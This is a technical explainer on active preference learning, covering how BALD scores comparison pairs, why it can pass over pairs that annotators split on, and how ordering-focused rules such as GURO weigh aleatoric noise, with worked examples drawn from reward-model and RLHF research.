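# Annotator disagreement in active preference learning: why BALD can pass over high-disagreement pairs, and what aleatoric-aware selection changes

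## Comparisons, disagreement and two kinds of uncertainty

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that estimates what people value from the choices they make. An annotator picks one of two items, and a model fits scores that account for the picks. The method suits qualities that people find easier to compare than to rate. A radiologist may struggle to grade an X-ray from 1 to 100 but still see at once which of two X-rays shows the more advanced disease. Developers of large language models use such comparisons in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns to score answers from those comparisons, and the developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

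In active preference learning, the learner chooses which pairs people compare. Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD), a widely used selection rule, favours the pair whose answer carries the most information about the model's parameters. When people split evenly on a pair, an answer may carry very little information, so BALD may pass the pair over. How much this matters depends on why people split and what the learned model is for.

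### The loop, and the price of a label

*Active preference learning for ordering items in- and out-of-sample* (Bergström, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure in a form that most work on the subject shares. The learner starts with a pool of items, a numerical description of each one and a budget of comparisons. In each round, an acquisition rule (a formula for the value of a label) scores the candidate pairs. The learner sends the highest-scoring pair to an annotator and refits the model with the answer. Refitting changes the scores, so the learner recomputes them each round until the budget runs out.

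It matters which pairs are chosen for labelling because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of items. 100 items make 4,950 pairs, and 1,000 items make 499,500. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large effort to curate preference data for reward models, estimates that one human-labelled pair costs $0.10 to $0.70 and takes 10 seconds to 5 minutes. A team of fewer than 20 trained annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. At that pace, labelling all the pairs from 1,000 items would take the team more than three years, and radiologists' time costs much more. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) also starts from the expense of labelling, and adds the whole field's premise that some pairs matter more than others.

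Having a language model supply the labels is cheaper. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared human and synthetic preference data at equal dollar budgets. Synthetic data achieved high win rates for as little as $200 to $400. Human data caught up on helpfulness only at budgets roughly a hundred times larger, and on summarization it did not catch up at any budget tested. This weakens the case for carefully selecting human labels where synthetic labels would do as well, but less so where the goal is to learn people's own opinions. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that three language models acting as judges all agreed more often with crowdworkers than with expert annotators, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points, so synthetic labels may replace some people's labels better than others'.

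### From scores to probabilities

Most of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model to connect scores with choices. Each item has a score r, often called its reward, and the probability that an annotator prefers item A to item B depends only on the difference between the two scores, the reward gap:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2.2 gives about 90%, and a gap of 4.6 gives 99%. At a gap of 2.2, then, nine annotators in ten should choose A. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the gaps unchanged, so the probabilities stay the same. Comparisons can therefore show only the differences between rewards, not their absolute level (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

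An item's score is usually a function of its description, in the simplest case a weighted sum of its features. The weights are the model's parameters, written θ. Because all items share these weights, one answer about two X-rays shifts the predicted order of many others. A model that fitted a separate score for each item could learn nothing about items outside its comparisons.

### Two pairs at 50%

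After a handful of labels, many settings of θ still fit the data. A Bayesian learner gives each a weight. Every new answer raises the weight of the settings under which that answer was likely and lowers the weight of the rest. The resulting probability distribution over parameters is the posterior, and each setting with appreciable weight is one plausible model.

Entropy measures how hard an outcome is to predict. For a choice between two items, with probability p for the first, it is

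H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

in units of bits. It peaks at 1 bit when p is 50%, and falls to 0.47 bits at 90% and 0.08 bits at 99%. (Some texts use another base for the logarithm. In Truong, in *Model-Based Preference Optimization*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, the same peak would come to 0.30.)

Suppose that only two models remain plausible, with equal weight, and that the learner is considering two pairs. On pair one, the first model predicts that 95% of annotators will choose A and the second predicts 5%. On pair two, both models predict 50%. The averaged prediction is 50% for each pair, with an entropy of 1 bit, so entropy sampling, which picks the pair whose answer is hardest to predict, ranks the pairs equally. However, if an annotator chooses A on pair one, the first model's weight rises from 50% to 95%, whereas either answer on pair two leaves the weights unchanged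 because both models gave it the same probability.

Pair one shows epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the right model and which more labels can reduce. Pair two shows aleatoric uncertainty, the variation in answers that would remain if the right model were known. The aleatoric part is usually calculated by taking the entropy of each plausible model's prediction and averaging the results. It is 0.29 bits for pair one and the full 1 bit for pair two. The rest of the total is the epistemic part, which BALD uses as the pair's score. It is 0.71 bits for pair one and 0 bits for pair two.

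*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011), which introduced BALD, uses "disagreement" to refer to parameter settings that disagree under the posterior, not to annotators who disagree. BALD would still score pair one highly if annotators were unanimous about it, as long as the learner was uncertain which way they lean. Pair two would score zero even though annotators might disagree about it often.

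### Why annotators split

Answers that divide close to half and half can come from at least three situations, and datasets contain all of them.

The two items may be about equally good. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that when annotators comparing language models could declare a draw, they did so more often as the estimated margin between the two models shrank (correlation −0.575). An annotator who has to choose between two nearly equal items will pick more or less at random.

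Careless or inconsistent answering can produce the same split even when one item is plainly better. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how language models should use what they remember about a user, discarded 151 of 972 judgments for incomplete response pairs, failed attention checks and other abnormal behaviour. Ten participants also came back after three days to judge the same answers again with their earlier choices hidden. Choices of "slightly better" were so unstable that the study left them out of its model tests. Ten people is a small sample, but the pattern suggests that people are most inconsistent on near-ties, so the two causes of disagreement overlap a good deal in practice.

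Alternatively, people may hold firm and opposite views. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets with several annotators per pair and found divergent preferences in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. For example, when a prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one answer was 356 words long and the other 53, and annotators differed over how much detail they wanted. Three of the researchers read 50 pairs from each dataset and assigned causes to the disagreements. Length was the most common cause in both, contributing to 38% and 44% of cases, while outright errors in the answers contributed to 14% and 24%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste or an underspecified prompt, and that annotator error explains much less. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect,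 because the researchers could not tell from reading a pair whether the same annotator would have given the same answer a week later.

The Bradley-Terry model describes all this with one number. The table gives an invented example. It models careless annotators with a reliability parameter that Liu and colleagues describe. The parameter multiplies the reward gap, so when it is near zero, answers are nearly random whatever the quality of the items.

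| Cause of the split | Gap in each annotator's own view | Share choosing A | Gap that Bradley-Terry fits | Same annotator, asked again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie | 0 for everyone | 50% | 0 | Switches half the time |
| Careless or inconsistent answering | 2.2 for everyone, reliability 0.1 | 55% | 0.2 | Switches about half the time |
| Population split | +4.6 for half, −4.6 for the other half | 50% | 0 | Repeats the answer 98% of the time |

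The fitted gaps are nearly the same, and collecting more anonymous answers would only estimate them more precisely. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) makes the general point that no estimator can use anonymous two-way answers alone to separate stable differences between people from forced choices by people who had no strict preference. Asking the same annotator the same question twice helps, as the last column of the table shows, but near-ties and carelessness would still look alike. Separating those requires seeing how the annotator performs on easy pairs. Asking annotators to rank several items at once may also help. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise answers cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more responses.

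When a Bradley-Terry fit matches the observed shares, the formula implies a small fitted gap for high-disagreement pairs, but trained reward models do not always behave that way. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on both datasets and found that the models predicted similar gaps for divergent pairs and for pairs where annotators agreed. The common practice of replacing several answers with the majority vote may be part of the reason, since it turns a three-to-one split into a plain win. It cannot be the whole reason, because the result also held when training included each annotator's answer separately.

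### Irreducible for which model?

The definition of aleatoric uncertainty refers to "the right model", but which model is right depends on the inputs it receives. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) gives an example in which two classes overlap when the learner sees one feature but separate cleanly once it sees a second, so what looked like irreducible noise was due to missing information.

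For preferences, the missing feature is often the identity of the person answering. If half of all annotators like long answers, a model given only the two texts can do no better than chance on the necklace pair, but one that is also given the annotator's taste for length can predict nearly every answer. Jha uses MultiPref, in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair, to gauge how often this might occur. Each group was unanimous on 2,885 pairs, and the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these. The answers to such a pair split two against two overall but do not vary within either group. Some of these reversals must be luck, because if all four people tossed coins, both groups would sometimes be unanimous, and they would be opposed in half of those cases. The 9.2% therefore mixes real differences between crowdworkers and experts with near-ties.

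*JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two uncertainties together, notes that adding input features lowers aleatoric uncertainty on average but can raise epistemic uncertainty. A model that learns separate preferences for experts and crowdworkers, for example, has more parameters to learn from the same number of labels. Plausible models that all predicted 50% for an anonymous annotator may disagree about what an expert would choose, so a pair that BALD had scored zero can become worth labelling.

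Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, define irreducible uncertainty in terms of the learner's loss function, learning method and data-gathering policy. On their account, uncertainty that a learner's own policy will never resolve is irreducible for that learner, even if another policy would resolve it. They also doubt that the usual entropy-based figures measure either reducible or irreducible uncertainty well when labels are few.

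### What the labels are for

A learner may want any of three things from its budget, and each has its own yardstick.

Houlsby and colleagues choose the question expected to most reduce the entropy of the posterior over the model's parameters, θ. This doesn't tie the learner to a particular use of the model, which is convenient when nobody yet knows what the use will be. But the entropy is computed without checking the model against any outside truth, so a model that has become confident and wrong still scores well.

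Bergström and colleagues want to put the items in the right order. They measure ordering error, the share of all item pairs that the learned model ranks the wrong way round, which is equivalent to the normalized Kendall's tau distance. Perfect knowledge of θ would give a perfect order, but they argue that reducing uncertainty about all parameters equally is likely to waste labels. The ranking depends only on the sign of the gap between two items' scores, so it makes no difference whether a clear pair has a gap of 3 or 5. The sign is hardest to establish for items with nearly equal scores.

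The goal may instead be to predict how annotators' opinions divide. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) measure the squared difference between the predicted and actual shares of annotators who prefer A, averaged over pairs. They represent the population with a small set of weighted reward functions instead of one, and the predicted share is the total weight of the functions that rank A higher. The same measure can be used to evaluate any model that outputs a probability.

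These measures can rank two models differently on the same pair. If 60% of people prefer A, a model that predicts 90% gets the order right but has a squared error of 0.09 on the share, while a model that predicts 48% gets the order wrong but has a squared error of 0.014.

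## Theory: what BALD rewards, and when it passes over high-disagreement pairs

The BALD score of a pair is the amount that the learner expects one answer to tell it about the parameters θ. Before asking, the learner can work out the posterior that would follow from each of the two possible answers. It averages the entropies of those two posteriors, giving more weight to the answer it considers more likely, and subtracts the average from the entropy it has now:

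BALD = H(θ) − E_y[H(θ | y)]

Here y is the answer, H(θ) is the entropy of the current posterior, H(θ | y) is the entropy after the learner sees y, and E_y is the average over the two answers.

Calculating this directly is slow. For 100 items, the learner would have to work out 9,900 trial posteriors, two per pair, before every question, and the entropy of a distribution over many parameters is hard to estimate anyway. Houlsby and colleagues avoid both problems with an identity from information theory. The parameters and the answer have the same joint entropy whichever of them one counts first:

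H(θ) + E_θ[H(y | θ)] = H(y) + E_y[H(θ | y)]

Moving one term to each side gives

BALD = H(y) − E_θ[H(y | θ)]

The right-hand side contains only entropies of a binary answer, so the learner can score every pair from the single posterior it already has. H(y) is the total uncertainty that entropy sampling uses, and the second term is its aleatoric part. The score is their difference, which is the same epistemic uncertainty as before.

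The entropy curve bends downwards everywhere, so the average entropy of the models' predictions is never larger than the entropy of their average prediction. The score is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when all plausible models give the pair the same probability, whatever that probability is. If every plausible model predicts that 90% of annotators will choose A, the answer has an entropy of 0.47 bits, but the BALD score is zero.

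In *Causal Preference Elicitation*, Bonilla, Zhao and Steinberg (2026) use BALD to choose which pairs of variables to ask experts about in order to infer causal relationships. They prove that the score also equals the average Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between the posterior after the answer and the posterior before it, so a pair scores highly when its answer is expected to change the learner's beliefs a lot.

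### Three pairs with the same average

Suppose again that two models are plausible and equally likely. The table shows three pairs on which their predictions average 50%.

| Share choosing A, according to each model | Entropy of the averaged prediction | Average of the two models' entropies | BALD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 90% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 40% and 60% | 1 bit | 0.97 bits | 0.03 bits |
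| 50% and 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Entropy sampling gives these pairs the same score, whereas BALD ranks the 10/90 pair far above the others. On the 40/60 pair, both models predict a lot of disagreement but differ on which item most annotators will prefer, so each answer gives only a little information about which model is right. One answer raises the favoured model's weight from 50% to 60% on this pair, compared with 90% on the 10/90 pair.

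To be 95% sure which model was right, a learner would need one item to be two answers ahead on the 10/90 pair, or eight answers ahead on the 40/60 pair. If each answer came from a different annotator, this would take about 2.4 questions on average for the 10/90 pair and 37 for the 40/60 pair. BALD passes over the 40/60 pair because the learner can find out the same thing with fewer questions about the 10/90 pair. If no pair like 10/90 were available, BALD would choose the 40/60 pair. It would never choose the 50/50 pair while any other pair had a positive score.

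BALD differs from entropy sampling only because of noise. Sporring (2026), in *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations*, points out that if every plausible model were certain of its answer, the entropies in BALD's second term would be zero and the two rules would be the same.

### When the plausible models are close together

After some labelling, the plausible models usually make similar predictions, and a simpler formula shows what drives the score. Let p be the averaged prediction for a pair and Var(p) the variance of the prediction across the posterior. Expand the entropy curve around p. The terms that are linear in the difference from p average to zero, so the first term to survive is the one that depends on how sharply the curve bends. With natural logarithms, that curvature is −1/(p(1 − p)), which gives

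BALD ≈ Var(p) / (2p(1 − p))

in nats, where one nat is 1.44 bits. For the 40/60 pair the variance is 0.1² = 0.01, so the formula gives 0.02 nats, or 0.029 bits, which matches the exact value. For the 10/90 pair it gives 0.46 bits instead of 0.53, because the two models are too far apart for an expansion around their average to work well.

*Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) makes the related argument that, for image classifiers, the plain variance of the predictions is the leading term in a series for the mutual information. This explains why variance, which takes less computation, often works as a substitute. But dividing by p(1 − p) matters when choosing preference pairs, because p differs from pair to pair.

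In a Bradley-Terry model, the prediction is the logistic function of the reward gap, and the slope of that function is p(1 − p). If the posterior standard deviation of the gap is s, then the standard deviation of the probability is about p(1 − p)s. Substituting this into the formula gives a second version:

BALD ≈ p(1 − p)s² / 2

The two formulas are for the same quantity, but they seem to rank pairs by disagreement in opposite orders. Take one pair with a prediction of 50% and another with 90%. If the learner's standard deviation is 5 percentage points on both probabilities, the scores are 0.007 and 0.020 bits, so BALD favours the pair that people agree on by a factor of nearly three. If the standard deviation is instead 0.5 on both gaps, the scores are 0.045 and 0.016 bits, and BALD favours the even split by the same factor. The ranking reverses because the logistic curve is steepest in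 the middle, so a standard deviation of 0.5 on the gap corresponds to 12.5 points on the probability at 50%, but only 4.5 points at 90%.

BALD therefore avoids disagreement when the learner's estimates of the two probabilities are equally precise, but not when its estimates of the two gaps are equally precise. In practice neither condition holds exactly, so BALD's selection depends on which pairs have a large s².

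Uncertainty about the gap also changes the averaged prediction. Bergström and colleagues approximate the effect by dividing the estimated gap by √(1 + πs²/8) before applying the logistic function. With an estimated gap of 2.4 and s = 1, the prediction is 88% instead of 92%. Entropy sampling would score this pair about the same as one whose gap the learner knew to be 2.0, but BALD would give the second pair a score of zero.

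### Similar items and distant items

The uncertainty about a gap depends on how the two items are related. Houlsby and colleagues treat the scores as a Gaussian process, a model in which items with similar descriptions have correlated scores. The variance of the gap, s², is the variance of A's score plus the variance of B's score, minus twice their covariance. If both scores have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.95, s² is 0.1. If they are uncorrelated, s² is 2. A learner may therefore be very uncertain about the score of each of two near-identical answers but fairly certain that the scores are close.

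For a linear model, we can calculate the trade-off exactly. The gap g is then the weighted sum of the differences between the two items' features. If the items move further apart in a fixed direction, such as "longer and more detailed", g and s both grow in proportion to the distance, so s² grows with the square of the distance. Meanwhile p(1 − p) shrinks, slowly at first and then exponentially. The score is proportional to g²p(1 − p), which is highest where g × tanh(g/2) = 2. This gives a gap of about 2.4, at which the model predicts that 92% of annotators will agree.

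| Reward gap | Predicted agreement | Entropy of the answer | BALD score, relative to its peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 1.00 bits | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.96 bits | 13% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.84 bits | 45% |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.41 bits | 100% |
| 4 | 98% | 0.13 bits | 64% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.02 bits | 20% |

Entropy sampling would first select the pairs at the top of this table, where annotators are almost evenly split, while BALD would start in the middle. BALD would even rank a pair with 98% agreement above one with 73%, because the items in the 98% pair are four times as far apart.

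The peak at 92% depends on already having a fairly precise estimate of how much the direction matters. If the standard deviation is half the estimated gap, there is still a 2% chance that people prefer the item the model ranks lower. Plausible models then make confident but contradictory predictions about extreme pairs, so the score approaches 0.16 bits as the items move further apart, compared with about 0.1 bits at a gap of 2.4. Early on, BALD may therefore choose pairs even more lopsided than 92%.

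The result also holds only among pairs whose feature differences lie along the same direction. A near-tie can come from two very different items whose strengths cancel out, such as a long answer with some mistakes and a short answer with none. Suppose length and accuracy both have an estimated weight of 1, and the learner is equally and independently uncertain about each. If A is 2 units longer and B is 2 units more accurate, the estimated gap is zero, but s² is large because it depends on the uncertainty in both weights. BALD would score this pair about nine times as high as the highest-scoring pair in which one item is equally ahead on both features. BALD therefore selects near-ties when the learner is still uncertain about how people trade one quality against another. It passes over near-ties between similar items, and over near-ties between dissimilar items once the learner has learned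 the trade-off.

*Reviving The Classics* (2025), a paper on reward models for language models, reaches similar advice from the older statistical theory of experimental design. It scores comparisons by the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, which summarizes how precisely a dataset determines the parameters. To make the determinant large, the learner should choose pairs with varied feature differences and probabilities not too close to 0 or 1. When uncertainty is small and the learner adds one pair at a time to its existing information, this criterion ranks candidates in the same order as BALD, because the logarithm of the determinant rises by about p(1 − p)s², twice the BALD score.

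### Noise that the model knows about

So far, one thing has determined how much annotators disagree, namely the size of the gap. Real answers may also be noisy for other reasons. A simple way to represent this is to give each pair a noise scale b that multiplies the gap:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(b × gap)

When b is 1, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The scale works like the reliability parameter in the table of causes above, except that it belongs to a pair instead of an annotator. Since the probability now moves b times as much for a given change in the gap, its standard deviation is about b × p(1 − p)s. The score depends on the variance, so it gains a factor of b²:

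BALD ≈ b²p(1 − p)s² / 2

Suppose two pairs have the same gap of 2.2 and the same uncertainty about that gap, but annotators answer one more reliably than the other. On the reliable pair (b = 1), 90% of annotators choose the better item, compared with 55% on the noisy pair (b = 0.1). The noisy pair's p(1 − p) is nearly three times as large, but its b² is only 0.01, so its score is about 1/36 of the reliable pair's. This is the clearest case in which BALD avoids disagreement, because the split is due to noise under the model and other queries should reveal more about the parameters.

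Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, derives the same square law for annotators with limited attention. He distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the items are close from those that are hard because the difference is hidden, as when a fluent answer contains a subtle error. People may split evenly in both cases. The number of labels needed to tell which item is better is proportional to 1/(b² × gap²), so halving b quadruples it. In a dataset of perceptual comparisons, Xing found that the equivalent of b varied sixfold between evaluators. For a near-tie, that would make one evaluator's label as informative as 36 of another's.

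The learner must know b to apply the discount. It cannot estimate b from anonymous labels, because they depend only on the product of b and the gap. A learner that assumes b = 1 everywhere will treat each label as fully reliable and fit a gap of 0.2. It won't discount the pair, and it will become increasingly sure of a gap that is far too small. Xing argues that when hurried reading causes the noise, choosing better questions cannot replace attention. Giving annotators more time or better tools could raise b, but an acquisition rule alone does not.

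For a learner that knows b, avoiding the pair makes sense if it can learn the same parameters from other pairs. It makes less sense if only the noisy pairs are informative about a particular parameter. For example, if people find it very hard to compare answers for accuracy but easy to compare them for length, BALD will use most of its early labels to learn about length, even if the developers care about accuracy.

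### How ordering error can stall while the learner keeps learning

BALD gives equal weight to every bit of information about θ. Halving the standard deviation of any one parameter lowers the entropy of a Gaussian posterior by exactly one bit, whether or not doing so could change the order of any two items.

An invented example shows how BALD can pass over high-disagreement pairs. Suppose that items fall into groups, where items from different groups differ in feature one and items in the same group differ only in feature two. The learner estimates the weight of feature one at 3, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the ranking of the groups is already almost certain. It estimates the weight of feature two at 0, with a standard deviation of 0.1, which gives no indication of how to rank items within a group. If the true weight of feature two is 0.1, then 52.5% of annotators prefer the better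 of two items that are one unit apart on that feature, which makes these high-disagreement pairs.

Suppose the learner can choose between only two kinds of question. It can compare items from different groups that are 0.8 units apart on feature one, which gives a gap of 2.4, or items from the same group that are one unit apart on feature two. The first kind scores 0.009 bits and the second 0.002 bits, so BALD selects between-group pairs. Each answer slightly reduces the uncertainty about the first weight, which lowers the score of the next between-group question. After about 320 answers, the scores are equal and BALD starts selecting pairs within groups.

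Over those 320 questions, the standard deviation of the first weight falls from 0.5 to 0.23 and the posterior loses about 1.1 bits of entropy, but the order of the items does not improve. If a fifth of all pairs are within groups, the expected ordering error stays at 10%, because the learner orders those pairs no better than chance. Using the same labels within groups would have cut the expected ordering error to about 5%, but BALD did not choose those pairs because they would have removed only 0.4 bits of entropy. This mismatch between entropy and ordering error could explain the plateaus in some experiments, and it is why GURO, the rule Bergström and colleagues propose, targets ordering error directly.

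BALD can also make predictions of how opinion is split less accurate, for a different reason. The expected squared error on a pair's predicted share is Var(p). BALD divides this variance by 2p(1 − p), which inflates the scores of pairs that people agree on. If the only goal were accurate shares, there would be no such reason to prefer the 90% pair to the 50% pair, since a 5-point error counts equally on both.

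More seriously, BALD can detect only the uncertainty that the posterior contains. Suppose the features leave out whatever divides people on a pair, so that every plausible model predicts that 80% of annotators prefer one response when the true share is 50%. The BALD score is then zero, so the learner won't select the pair. Labels from other pairs may never correct the prediction, even as the posterior over θ continues to narrow. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* notes more generally that the score relies on the model's forecast of the answers it would get, so the expected information gain may be wrong when that forecast is wrong.

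### Why a plateau may be temporary

In the example with groups, BALD eventually selects the pairs it neglected. This should happen more generally when the model is right and the learner calculates the posterior exactly. Asking repeatedly about the same kinds of pair lowers their scores, while a pair whose label would still be informative keeps a positive score, so the neglected pair eventually has the highest score. An experiment that ends after 200 labels might therefore show only a flat line, even if the line would have fallen by 1,000 labels.

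Proofs of convergence only partly support this. Bonilla and colleagues show that the posterior concentrates on the true causal graph, up to graphs that the data cannot distinguish, if experts favour the correct answer and the learner queries every ambiguous pair infinitely often. They describe this as a guarantee under idealized coverage, and use experiments to judge what happens on a finite budget. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, also prove convergence when a learner chooses pairs adaptively. They satisfy the proof's conditions with ε-greedy exploration, in which the learner picks a pair at random in a small fraction of rounds instead of using its acquisition rule. This is easy to add, but the guarantee then comes partly from the random queries. Neither proof shows how many labels it would take for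 a particular plateau to end.

If the model is wrong, more labels may not help. Xing gives an example with three items, A, B and C, where A is the best and C the worst. Most annotators choose the better item in every pair, but they see the difference between B and C ten times as clearly as the difference between A and C. A Bradley-Terry model must fit B's large margin over C and A's small margin over C with one score per item, so it ranks B above A even with unlimited data. Because the fit depends on how often the learner selects each pair, the acquisition rule can affect which mistakes remain. A flat curve alone doesn't show whether a failure is of this kind or temporary, but checking the model's predictions against annotators' answers on randomly chosen pairs might reveal a mismatch.

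### What BALD does well

BALD still suits the job that Houlsby and colleagues gave it. If the learner has one label left and wants to know as much as possible about θ, the pair with the highest BALD score is the best choice by definition, provided that the posterior is right. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) compare this goal with another common one in active learning, making the retrained model's predictions as accurate as possible. For that goal, the best single question is the one with the greatest expected error reduction. To calculate this, the learner has to retrain the model on each possible answer and measure how its error changes over all the inputs it will face. In their one-dimensional example, where every quantity is known, the two goals select different inputs.

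Optimality for one label does not carry over automatically to a budget of several hundred, since a question that looks poor now may be valuable in combination with later ones. Finding the best set of questions is computationally intractable in general. Houlsby and colleagues defend the greedy approach by citing earlier theoretical work in which choosing one question at a time comes close to the best possible result. Such results concern the reduction of uncertainty about θ, so they don't protect against a plateau in ordering error. (When a learner buys labels in batches, it also has to avoid questions that duplicate each other.)

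BALD's treatment of noise is often an advantage. Houlsby and colleagues built an artificial classification task with a block of noisy points on the boundary between two classes. Entropy sampling did badly because it kept choosing points from the block, where labels were unpredictable and gave little information. BALD avoided the block. On many real datasets, the two rules did about equally well, and Houlsby and colleagues took this as a sign that those datasets contained little noise. Their three preference datasets came from converting numerical measurements into comparisons, so they provide little evidence about pairs on which people hold opposing views.

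*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* offers a further explanation of BALD's success. In its simulations, the BALD score was a poor estimate of how much a model's predictive uncertainty would fall in the long run, but a better estimate of how much the next answer would reduce uncertainty about the parameters. BALD also produced more accurate models than entropy sampling in the paper's active learning experiments, though rules that target the predictions of interest can do better.

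Jayasinghe and colleagues retarget selection in this way for rankings. They keep the one-step logic but score each question by its expected effect on the order of the items, on the uncertainty about their ranks, or on how well separated their scores are. In simulations, none of the three was best throughout. A rule based on the entropy of each pair recovered rankings best at low and moderate noise, and the rule based on separation did better at the highest noise levels. So even when the goal is the ordering, whether a more elaborate rule is worth using depends on how noisy the answers are.

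Choosing the pairs on which the model is currently most wrong is also not enough. Paplhám and colleagues tested this on image datasets with several human labels per image, which let them calculate how far each prediction was from the best possible one. Selecting images by this true error performed close to or below random selection on the classification datasets. On a dataset of faces labelled by apparent age, it beat random selection, but standard uncertainty scores generally did better. The model's error on one image is a weak predictor of how much a label for that image would improve its predictions for the others.

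## Theory: rules that weigh noise for the sake of the ordering

Ordering error depends only on the sign of each reward gap, so a rule for reducing it has to find the pairs whose sign the learner could still get wrong. Bergström and colleagues start by asking how good an ordering a given set of comparisons can guarantee, then identify the quantity that limits the guarantee and choose comparisons that reduce that quantity.

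### A bound on ordering error

The analysis uses the linear Bradley-Terry model with d features per item. The predicted probability for a pair is σ(θ·z), where z is the difference in the two items' features. The learner fits the weights θ by maximum likelihood, choosing those that make the answers so far most probable. The analysis assumes that the true weights and the features are bounded, that the questions so far vary enough to determine every weight, and that no two items tie.

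Each question adds p(1 − p)zzᵀ to the Fisher information matrix, H, and the standard deviation of a pair's gap is s = √(zᵀH⁻¹z). With a Gaussian posterior and a weak prior, this is the same s as in the BALD formula.

Suppose that the true share of annotators who choose A is more than Δ away from 50%. The fitted model then gets the order wrong only if its prediction misses the true share by more than Δ. After T answers, the probability of such a miss is at most 2dT(α + β), where

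α = exp(−Δ² / (8dC[p(1 − p)s]²)) and β = exp(−Δ / (dCs²))

Here p is the fitted model's prediction and C is a constant that depends on the bounds in the assumptions. The result holds once α and β are both below 1/(4dT). For near-ties, α is the larger term. For example, if p is about 50% and Δ is 0.05, the exponent in α is a tenth of the exponent in β. For very lopsided pairs, p(1 − p) is close to zero, so α almost vanishes.

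Adding up these probabilities over all pairs gives an upper bound on the expected ordering error. Bergström and colleagues simplify the sum by using the worst pair, and conclude that the probability of a large ordering error falls exponentially with T, at a rate that depends mainly on the largest value of p(1 − p)s among all pairs. Here s is the epistemic factor, and p(1 − p), the variance of a single answer, is the aleatoric factor. The learner therefore needs a more precise estimate of the gap for pairs on which annotators disagree more, because a small error there could reverse the order.

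The theory helps show which pairs hold the ordering back, but its guarantee is much too weak to set a labelling budget. With 35 features, as in one of the team's X-ray tasks, C is at least 27 if the true weight vector has a length of at most 1. For a pair on which 60% of annotators agree, the condition on α would then require more than three million answers, although the majority among about 65 annotators would usually be right.

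### GURO and its Bayesian variant

Greedy Uncertainty Reduction for Ordering (GURO) selects the pair for which the limiting quantity is currently largest:

GURO = p(1 − p)s

One answer reduces the pair's s² to s²/(1 + p(1 − p)s²). It also reduces the uncertainty about other pairs whose gaps correlate with this pair's gap.

BayesGURO, the Bayesian variant, selects the pair with the largest posterior variance of the predicted probability, Var(p). It nearly agrees with GURO, because GURO's score, p(1 − p)s, approximates the standard deviation of that probability and so is roughly the square root of BayesGURO's score. The approximation breaks down when the learner knows very little. If two equally plausible models predict 10% and 90%, the standard deviation is 0.4, but GURO's formula gives 0.55, which is above the maximum possible value of 0.5.

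Bergström and colleagues estimate the variance from 50 random draws from the posterior. Such an estimate is typically off by about 20%, so pairs with similar scores may swap ranks. This randomness helps when a learner requests labels in batches, because a deterministic rule would fill the whole batch with the same pair. BayesGURO can also use prior knowledge about the weights.

Var(p) is also the expected squared error in the predicted share of annotators who prefer one item in a pair. A rule derived for ordering therefore selects the pairs for which the model's estimate of that share is most uncertain. This suggests that the rule might also suit a learner meant to predict how opinion divides, provided the model can represent the division.

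We don't yet know whether GURO is optimal. The bound applies to any set of questions, and GURO reduces it greedily, one question at a time. Bergström and colleagues note that nobody has yet found a tight bound for a particular algorithm with a fixed budget, even in related problems.

### Where GURO and BALD part ways

Squaring GURO's score does not change its ranking of pairs, and makes it easier to compare with BALD. The squared score is [p(1 − p)]²s², whereas BALD is approximately p(1 − p)s²/2. Because the squared score uses the square of the answer's variance, p(1 − p), GURO favours near-ties more strongly than BALD does. The table shows three invented pairs.

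| Pair | Predicted share choosing one item | Standard deviation of the gap | BALD (nats) | GURO | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.2 | 0.0050 | 0.050 | 1 |
| B | 90% | 0.4 | 0.0072 | 0.036 | 0.47 |
| C | 50% | 0.05 | 0.0003 | 0.013 | 1 |

BALD selects pair B. Its order is practically certain, because its estimated gap of 2.2 is more than five standard deviations from zero, but another answer would still make that estimate more precise. GURO selects pair A, whose order is unknown. Entropy sampling gives A and C the same score, even though the learner has much less left to learn about C. Halving the standard deviation of the gap would take about 300 answers for A and about 4,800 for C. C's order is also unknown, but its gap is probably below 0.1 in either direction, so at most about 52.5% of annotators prefer the better item.

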